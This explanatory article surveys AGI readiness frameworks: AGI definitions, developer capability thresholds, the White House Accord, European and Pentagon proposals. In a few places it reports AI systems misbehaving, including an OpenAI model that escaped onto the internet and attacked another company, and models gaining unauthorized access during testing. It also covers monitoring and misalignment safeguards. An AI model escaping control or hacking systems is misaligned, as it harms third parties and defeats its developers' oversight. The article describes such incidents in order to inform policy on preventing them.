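# AGI readiness frameworks: proposals for preparing for artificial general intelligence, their triggers and their critics

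## What AGI readiness means and where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An AGI readiness framework, or preparedness plan, sets out who should do what to prepare for it, and when. AI companies, governments and research institutes have written such plans. They cover subjects as varied as computer security at AI laboratories, the powers of regulators and the income of people whose jobs disappear.

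OpenAI had a team called AGI Readiness until October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led it, took readiness to mean being ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". That definition doesn't depend on AGI arriving on a particular day. But a plan that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a definition of AGI, and people have defined it in several ways.

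### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must work on their own, so a tool that needs a person at every step does not qualify. They must also do better than people, not just match them. Economically valuable work is work that somebody would pay for, which includes bricklaying and nursing as well as accountancy, so on a literal reading the definition requires capable robots.

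*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single line with a grid that rates systems by performance and breadth. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A narrow system handles one task or a bounded set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman and still be far from AGI. The paper rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" and placed no system at any higher general level. The researchers thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

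*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses a working definition that falls between the other two: AI systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". Like OpenAI's definition, it is based on economically useful work, but it leaves out physical work and requires AI only to match humans, not outperform them. Negele and colleagues found it plausible, though quite uncertain, that AGI in this sense could emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

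The same system can qualify as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. A system might do the work of an average accountant, translator or programmer, and of most other people with desk jobs, but need someone to check on it every hour and be unable to do physical work. Under the RAND Europe definition, it is AGI. On DeepMind's grid, it is "Competent AGI", one level above where the researchers put ChatGPT in 2023. Under OpenAI's charter, it is not AGI and might not become AGI for many years. A forecast made with one definition is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive under another. People also dispute whether anyone could apply any of the three definitions to a real model and get an answer that others would accept.

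### Two neighbouring ideas

"AI readiness" usually means that an organisation can get some benefit from software that vendors already sell. A hospital is AI-ready in this sense if its records are in order, its staff know how to use the tools and its lawyers have reviewed the contracts. It could meet all these conditions and still have no plan for AGI. AGI readiness is about what the hospital, or the ministry above it, would do if software could handle most of the doctors' desk work, or if somebody attacking the hospital's network had software that good.

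Technical safety research is more closely related to readiness. Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. People who work on readiness need those results, but they mostly study questions about institutions. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* (2024), Brundage's main subjects at OpenAI were the effects on society of language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and the governance of compute (the processing power that AI runs on). Work on any of these could fully succeed without making any model safer to run.

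Staff at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* call knowing the dangers "necessary but not sufficient", and ask what people need to plan for now. They have run hundreds of simulations in which policymakers, executives and academics practise for disruption by advanced AI. Still, preparing for AGI overlaps with safety research. If nobody can measure whether a model would resist being switched off, a planner cannot write a rule that depends on the answer.

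### The parts of a framework

A complete framework has five parts: a trigger, an action, a responsible actor, legal authority and a review. In an invented example, a small country has a public institute that tests AI models, and its electricity regulator worries that someone will use a model to attack the grid. The regulator sets out the five parts of its plan in a short table.

| Part | Question | The invented plan |
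|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets the plan in motion? | In the institute's tests, a model breaks into a replica of the grid's control network, without human help, in five of ten attempts |
| Action | What happens then? | Within ten days the grid operator cuts its control rooms off from the public internet |
| Responsible actor | Who has to move? | The head of the electricity regulator, who gives the order |
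| Legal authority | What entitles that person to act? | A section of the electricity act that allows protective orders for up to 60 days |
| Review | Who checks the plan, and when? | A parliamentary committee votes before day 60 on renewing the order; the institute revises its test every six months |

The trigger here is a capability threshold, a level of ability in a specific area at which stronger safeguards are due. The threshold does not mention AGI, so a plan can be part of preparing for AGI without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived. A trigger can also be an event, such as a real break-in, or a judgement, such as a minister's decision that the danger has become too great. Policy writers use the term "if-then commitment" for an organisation's promise to take a stated action if a stated trigger is met.

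Besides a trigger and an action, the plan needs three parts that are easier to forget: legal authority, a responsible actor and a review. Without legal authority, the regulator can only ask, and a grid operator that would lose money by complying may well refuse. If the plan names no responsible actor, every public body waits for another to respond when the institute publishes an alarming result. Without a review, the country could keep its control rooms offline for years because of a test that every new model passes, long after engineers have fixed the weakness the test was built around.

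Some preparations need no trigger. The grid operator could train its staff to run the network by hand this year, and the training would be useful in the next big storm. Planners call this a no-regrets measure, meaning a step worth taking whether or not AGI arrives soon.

### From OpenAI's charter to the end of its readiness team

OpenAI had the beginnings of a plan in 2018. In its charter, it defined AGI, acknowledged that the timeline was uncertain, and made a few commitments for the period before AGI, including a promise to assist a rival in the last stage of AGI development instead of racing it.

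OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This definition didn't mention work, so the company now had two definitions in circulation. OpenAI argued that safety and capabilities often have to progress together, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. It also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems, distribute their benefits and share access to them.

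Much of this was aspiration. The firmest parts concerned the company itself. They were the charter's clause on assisting others and a cap on what shareholders could earn, which OpenAI offered as ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome. In October 2025, OpenAI added a note at the top of the essay warning that its information about the company's structure was out of date. Any plan that relies on a company's structure has this weakness, since the company can usually change that structure.

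According to Fortune (2024), the AGI Readiness team was responsible for developing policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Until shortly before the team ended, it included a group of economic researchers under Pamela Mishkin. On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years to continue his work with fewer constraints. In a post explaining the decision, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either.

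People often quote that line, usually without what came next. Brundage added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also distinguished it from whether the company and the world were on track to be ready by the time it mattered. He was less categorical about that, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to spend the rest of his career on AI policy. The statement is an informed insider's judgement about October 2024, not a prediction of failure, and it includes no measure of readiness that others could check.

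OpenAI disbanded the team at the same time. ITPro reported that the economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and that the other members went to various teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy for frontier models, resigned some weeks later and told colleagues that, with the team gone, she could pursue the mission more effectively from outside. Most of the people were still at OpenAI, so the change does not show that the company had stopped preparing for AGI, but it no longer had one group responsible for readiness as a whole.

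Brundage went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* page lists him as its director. By then research institutes were writing readiness plans for governments, as Negele and colleagues did for Europe in December 2025. OpenAI, meanwhile, talked about AGI less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focused more on the present and on the question of power than the charter did.

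### Why US documents now speak of "super intelligence"

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is beyond AGI and far better than the best people in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the US government has used almost the same word for AI of every kind.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the change in terminology to July 2025, when President Donald Trump complained at the launch of his AI Action Plan that he could not stand the word "artificial". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled users of his social network on several alternatives, and three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. An executive order on 29 September requires federal agencies to use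 "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

So far, the order has changed only the name. As the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, and "super intelligence" has the meaning that federal law already gave to "artificial intelligence". That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which includes email spam filters. A new legal definition may follow. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose one, as Dickey (2026) noted in *AI by any other name?*, and that period ended on 28 November.

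Artificial superintelligence has yet another meaning in a bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. Roll Call reported the proposal in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the day after Trump's UN speech. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and also to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is very close to what most other people call AGI. In Washington in the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" could therefore refer to a spam filter, to AGI or to a machine cleverer than any human, depending on whose document it was in.

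Spelling helps a little. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that industry tends to write "superintelligence" and the White House "Super Intelligence", although her own headline uses one word for the White House's term. The agencies are not consistent either. Giella found a State Department page that describes a supply-chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then goes back to "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it.

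This can mislead people who read readiness plans. The federal Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance about compliance with rules on AI, although its name suggests that it prepares for machines beyond human ability. Worse, if an agency wrote a plan that was to start "when super intelligence is deployed", the trigger would have been met decades ago under the order's definition.

### The main views on how to prepare

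People who think about preparing for AGI disagree over who should move first and what the preparations are for. Many AI developers favour setting their own thresholds and strengthening safeguards when a model reaches them. Some people, including Negele and colleagues, who want a European preparedness plan, think governments must first be able to understand what is coming. Others reply that understanding achieves little unless governments also have the power to test and limit frontier models. Emergency planners assume that something will eventually go wrong and want governments to settle beforehand who will do what. Security strategists worry about preparing while rival states compete, and argue over whether to rely on resilience, deterrence or an agreed delay. Some economists think the main task is to work out how people will earn a living, or live without earning one, if AI takes over much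 of the paid work. Some critics think AGI is the wrong thing to plan for.

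## The view that developers should prepare through thresholds of their own

Several companies that build frontier models have written their own preparedness plans, which rely on capability thresholds. The practice began in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an institute that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, among them Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

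Most people who favour this approach also want governments to act, but they think, with good reason, that developers should do the first and most detailed part of the preparation.

### Why it might be a job for developers

Developers see a model's new abilities before anyone else. Their staff have the model for weeks or months before release, and can test it with the safeguards switched off and watch how it behaves when colleagues use it for real work. A government ministry usually sees the model, or a description of it, only at the end of that period.

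The developer can also act on its findings the same day. One night in 2026, after a round of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a model's cybersecurity capability had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It told the public the next day. OpenAI had written that threshold in December 2023, well before any model came near it, so nobody first had to argue about what would count as dangerous.

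Legislatures are much slower than developers to change rules. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months. But a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and developers have done both.

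With thresholds, a developer also does not have to decide what counts as AGI. It only has to answer narrower questions, such as whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. People who expect AGI in two years and people who think the concept is confused can both accept that ability as a reason for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic says it wants rules that are "proportional, iterative, and exportable". They should put heavy burdens only on models dangerous enough to need them, change as the company learns, and be suitable for other companies, and eventually lawmakers, to adopt. There is fairly good evidence that such rules are exportable. METR lists twelve companies with frameworks, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both cover much of the same ground.

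OpenAI now keeps a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The company explains there that its own thresholds do not depend on legal compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a law applies. OpenAI's rules would therefore cover a small model that turned out to be unusually good at breaking into computers, even if the law did not.

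All this makes a strong case for having developers do the measuring, but a weaker one for letting them decide what happens next, because a company that finds a danger in its own product loses money by holding the product back. Supporters reply that a published policy can counter this incentive. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy, it recalled that it had wanted the original to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to encourage rivals to match it. Employees and journalists can also notice when a company breaks a public rule, which puts real pressure on the company, but only if the rule is clear enough for them to tell that it has been broken.

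### From a named danger to a decision on release

The companies often change these documents, so the version matters. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026. The process is broadly the same at all three companies.

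According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI put less well understood dangers into a separate group for research. Requiring a danger to be measurable is sensible, since nobody can apply a threshold without a measurement, but it also means that a serious danger can stay off the list because no one has worked out how to test for it.

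OpenAI uses two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its explanation of the framework to introduce lower, early-warning thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes these as the point at which a risk is significant but not yet critical, and at which the company begins a proportionate assessment.

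Developers run automated tests on new models and bring in experts for closer study when the results are worrying. Tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better tools might always bring the ability out. A careful developer therefore treats a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can rule that out. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its announcement about cybersecurity.

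The wording of the threshold is still open to interpretation. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who thought the Critical threshold might require a more severe break-in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the incident did not count, OpenAI would have a lot to explain about how the threshold worked.

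Developers apply three main kinds of safeguards. Security controls keep thieves from copying the model, misuse safeguards keep customers from getting dangerous help from it, and misalignment safeguards guard against the model acting against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 text, found that a High rating in biology leads to security controls and, before outside release, misuse safeguards. A High rating in cybersecurity leads to both, and probably also to misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

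**Deciding on release.** At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reads both and judges how much risk is left. OpenAI says the group then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before wide release.

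Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from this pattern. Earlier versions centred on AI Safety Levels, a series of standards that models had to meet as they became more capable. In version 3.4, these levels appear only in an appendix of notes. The main chapters cover Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of its own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, for which the policy provides outside reviewers. Another appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI has such a provision too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

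### One threshold in three documents: AI that automates AI research

Automated AI research is the ability on these lists most relevant to AGI. If a model could do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help build the next one faster, and models might reach every other threshold sooner than planned. OpenAI says such abilities "could also create new challenges for human control of AI systems".

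The ability to do AI research also differs from the other dangers because the harm would begin inside the developer. A model that can help make a weapon is most dangerous when outsiders can use it. But a developer has every reason to use a model that can do AI research as soon as it works, long before selling it, so a safeguard that starts at public release would come too late.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The higher threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. One sign of this is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The other is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

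Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two thresholds. The lower one was AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper one was AI that could speed up the whole field enough to make two years of progress in one, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, describes the danger more broadly, as AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, first-rate research teams in any field where fast progress might threaten international security, such as AI research or weapons development.

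The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI development. The acceleration threshold is reached when people have used a model to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The automation threshold is reached when a model could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

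| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | AI can replace an entry-level remote researcher (2025 version) | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Upper threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | AI can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
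| What must follow | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has set safeguards for that level | A public Risk Report on the danger and how Anthropic is handling it | Stronger security, and a safety case even for large-scale use inside the company |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

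These thresholds are far apart, as a hypothetical laboratory illustrates. If AI assistants made its researchers so productive that progress ran at one and a half times the old speed, its model would probably be High under OpenAI's rules. People could argue over whether 50% is "substantial" under Google DeepMind's rules, and the laboratory would not have reached Anthropic's upper threshold, which requires a doubling. If progress later reached three times the old speed, the laboratory would be well past Anthropic's upper threshold but short of the factor of five required by OpenAI's speed test for Critical. It might not have reached Google DeepMind's automation threshold either if it still needed people to choose the experiments.

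Each of the three companies measures something that matters, but they measure different things. "Our model has not crossed the threshold for automated AI research" therefore means something different at each company, and a government could not simply ask all three to report when they cross that threshold.

The ability to do AI research is harder to measure than abilities in biology or cybersecurity. Developers can give a model research tasks and compare its performance with people's. OpenAI has tested whether models can reproduce published papers and make coding changes that its own engineers had made. Anthropic has had models speed up training code and has asked its researchers how much help they get from models. Google DeepMind has used a set of research problems that human experts had also attempted. These tests are proxies for the ability in the threshold, because a model can do well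 on an eight-hour problem with a clear score and still be poor at choosing which problems are worth working on.

Developers can measure speed more directly, but only afterwards, and OpenAI calls its own speed test a lagging indicator. A laboratory whose rate of progress has doubled has probably also hired more people and bought many more chips, so it would have to work out how much of the doubling was due to AI. If it waits several months to confirm the trend, during those months it will already have the ability it was supposed to prepare for.

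The frameworks differ at least as much in what they require once a threshold is reached as in the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical is the most drastic, because it halts all development until the company has decided what would be safe enough. It is also the easiest to escape, since OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. Google DeepMind's approach is better suited to dangers that arise inside the company, because in 2025 it extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The company also recommends high levels of security, although, as ConductAtlas notes, it acknowledges that such measures are fully effective only if the industry adopts them broadly. Anthropic relies on explaining itself to the public and to outside reviewers, which is the most useful of the three approaches for informing outsiders but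 constrains the company least.

In all three cases, people inside the company make the final decision. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend against a release but can't stop one. This is to be expected of a company's internal rules. A government that likes the approach has to decide how much to add to it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models gained unauthorized access during testing.

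Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social. It runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

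1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
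4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

The Accord goes beyond the company frameworks by calling for every signatory to have an outside auditor, a board committee, and controls during training, which is when a model that can do AI research would first matter. But it sets no capability threshold of its own at which a company must do more or stop. Its four layers are supposed to be in place all the time. Each signatory keeps its own thresholds, so the differences over automated AI research remain. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same text as companies whose main business is building models.

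The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the text, however, the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

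The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as if that largely settled the matter. Amodei, who has argued for slowing down frontier development, signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". Both defend thresholds and internal controls in some form. They disagree over whether these are the whole plan or just the part that a company can do on its own.

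Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would be members. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a matter of national security. Seniority alone does not give the group an inspector's right to see an audit.

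Critics focused on what would happen to a company that signed the Accord and then did nothing. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the text states no consequences, and safety advocates replied to Trump that a morally binding agreement is not enforceable. Two of the Accord's main demands, controls against hacking and outside auditors, already appear in draft state and federal rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

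Wheeler's complaint seems more serious. A penalty would be easy to add, but there would be few violations to punish. A company could hire an auditor, choose which controls the auditor looks at, send the report to its own directors and comply fully, even if the report was damning. Enforcing a rule about automated AI research would require someone outside the company who knows where the threshold is, can run the test, and has the right to see the result. The Accord gives nobody outside the companies that job, and most governments would not yet have the staff to do it.

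## The view that governments must first understand what is coming

To check what a company says about its model, a government needs staff who understand the model. It also needs its own opinion on how near AGI is before it can prepare for it. People who hold this view think the first step is an authoritative assessment, meaning one official account of what AI can do, where it may be in five or ten years, and what the country would have to change.

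Suppose a finance minister has to decide whether to help pay for a large data centre that will take five years to build. If AGI is six years away, the country may need it badly. If AGI is forty years away, the chips will be obsolete long before then, and the money could have gone to hospitals. The ministers of labour and defence face similar choices, and each may rely on whichever adviser or company reached them first. Working from several estimates at once is worse for a government than having one wrong estimate that it keeps revising, because one ministry may retrain people for jobs that another expects to disappear.

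People who doubt that AGI is coming have as much reason to want the assessment as people who expect it. Negele and colleagues, who made the case for such an assessment in Europe in December 2025, warn that bad policy could do serious harm, whether governments invest too early or fail to secure access to critical AI.

The argument is also about timing, because a government that starts hiring experts only after an alarming test result will spend crucial weeks working out what the result means. Even the United States, home to most of the leading developers, is short of this expertise. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that, according to a survey of national security experts, the government cannot verify the claims of frontier AI laboratories.

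### The proposal for a European AGI Preparedness Report

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference that when negotiators agreed the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this to happen the following year. A careful assessment of the timing would have been useful to the EU whether or not she was right, because either its budget rested on an assumption that was wrong by about a quarter of a century, or the head of the Commission was misinformed about one of the most important questions in front of her.

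To examine statements of this kind, Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 English-language sources between July and November 2025. They concluded from two kinds of evidence that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

The first is what forecasters think. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by the 2040s. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people publish and update forecasts, put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024, the median forecast was 2031, even though the site's definition of AGI includes robotics. The heads of the big AI companies expect AGI within two to five years, but they have a commercial interest in saying so.

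Formal models point to much later dates. When the research group Epoch AI combined several of them in 2023, it got an 8% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution by 2030, and a median date in the 2080s. Forecasts that relied on people's overall judgement gave 25% by 2030 and a median in the mid-2040s. The range of 2030 to 2040 is much closer to these judgement-based forecasts, and Negele and colleagues present it as one plausible scenario, not a precise forecast. How far to trust any such forecast is disputed, but planners do not need an exact date, because a one-in-four chance within a few years would be reason enough to prepare.

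The second kind of evidence concerns the inputs to AI. Since 2020, the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and the amount of training data 3.6-fold. Better algorithms have also made each unit of computation about three times as effective every year. Together, the growth in computation and the improvement in algorithms have increased "effective compute" about 15-fold a year. Three years at that pace would give a developer the equivalent of more than 3,000 times the computation it started with.

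Negele and colleagues then asked what might stop this growth:

- **Data.** By late 2024 developers had already used most of the good text on the internet. They have since found another source, in which a model attempts many problems, software or another model checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on what worked. This works well for code and mathematics, and less certainly where nobody can easily check an answer.
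- **Electricity.** AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than the total generating capacity of Poland.
- **Money.** Investors might lose patience if revenue disappoints.
- **Ideas.** Better algorithms may become harder to find. On the other hand, AI may help to find them. One theoretical study put the chance that automated research squeezes three years of progress into four months at 40%.

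They expect that some of these could slow progress, but found none that clearly rules out AGI in the near future. Governments therefore can't safely dismiss the possibility. But this doesn't show that a model trained with 3,000 times the computation would be able to do most people's jobs, because the growth figures measure what goes into a model rather than what it can do.

The evidence is also ageing. In May 2026 Negele and colleagues reissued the report as an academic paper with a new abstract, different formatting and no executive summary, but they added no new findings. The review still stops in November 2025, so a minister who reads it now gets a picture of AI that is more than a year old.

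Negele and colleagues judged Europe's preparedness by its awareness of frontier AI, its competitive position and the strength of its existing strategies, and found all three inadequate. Europe has no leading AI companies, so its officials often depend on outsiders for information, which makes technical claims hard to assess. The EU's AI Office was comparatively well staffed but had a narrow mandate and a fairly small budget. Germany did not take part in important international forums on AI safety. Britain, which is outside the EU, had gone further with its AI Security Institute.

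Europe's competitive position was worse. European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6% of the world's venture capital for AI. Energy was more expensive, and many of the best researchers left for richer American companies. Europe has one powerful source of leverage, the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using it against partners would be politically delicate. As for strategies, the EU had several AI programmes, spread over many Commission departments and member states, while defence and intelligence remained largely national matters.

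An assessment could close only the first of these gaps, since it would not supply electricity or bring researchers back from California. But it could help Europe decide which of the other gaps are worth the cost of closing and which it could tolerate by buying AI from abroad.

Negele and colleagues want the European Commission president to order an AGI Preparedness Report with the standing of the Draghi Report, the study of EU competitiveness by former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi. Their official summary calls for a lead author with strong technical credibility and the highest political standing, a small team of experts, and delivery ideally within six months. The lead author would set out how Europe can gain economically from AGI and stay sovereign, how it can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability.

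The author would have to say which capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself, and which steps belong to the EU and which to national governments. A dedicated event would then be held for the author to present the report to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. This event may matter most, because a technical report is harder to ignore when 27 leaders have heard it and journalists are waiting for the outcome. Still, the proposal would produce only recommendations. It includes no trigger and obliges nobody to carry them out.

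A panel of experts chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn had made a more ambitious proposal in May 2025, writing for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel recommended a special session on AGI and a global observatory that would track progress and give member states early warning. It also proposed a certification system for trustworthy AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an agency for AGI. The observatory would do for all states what Negele and colleagues want done for Europe, but permanently.

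### The Pentagon's steering committee

The U.S. Congress has made an assessment compulsory, at least for the armed forces. The annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, includes *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). This section gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any that exists.

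The deputy secretary, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the country's second-ranking military officer, jointly lead the committee. The law also names the department's chief digital and AI officer, the second-in-command of each of the five military services and of the National Guard Bureau, and the four under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The secretary can add others. These officials can move budgets and change training, which a panel of outside scientists could not, but they are also among the busiest people in the Pentagon.

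The law grew partly out of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. The bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with almost the same members as in the final law, but with five duties instead of six.

| Duty in the law | Counterpart in the July 2025 bill |
|---|---|
| Write a policy in advance for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any existing ones, including AGI | None |
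| Analyse forecasts, over several time horizons, for technologies that could lead to AGI | Analyse the current trajectory of those technologies |
| Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI | Assess adversaries' progress towards AGI |
| Analyse how advanced AI in military networks might affect future commanders | Analyse the military applications and implications of AGI |
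| Draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, covering people's ability to override it | Draw up a strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways of paying for it, such as loans |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences | The same, for AGI only |

Most of the changes are improvements. The bill treated AGI mainly as something to acquire before an adversary did, although it asked for "ethical and policy guardrails". The law adds human override and a policy written before the systems exist. It also requires the committee to meet at least every three months, which the bill did not. The final version combines Senate and House provisions, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that helped shape the text in both chambers.

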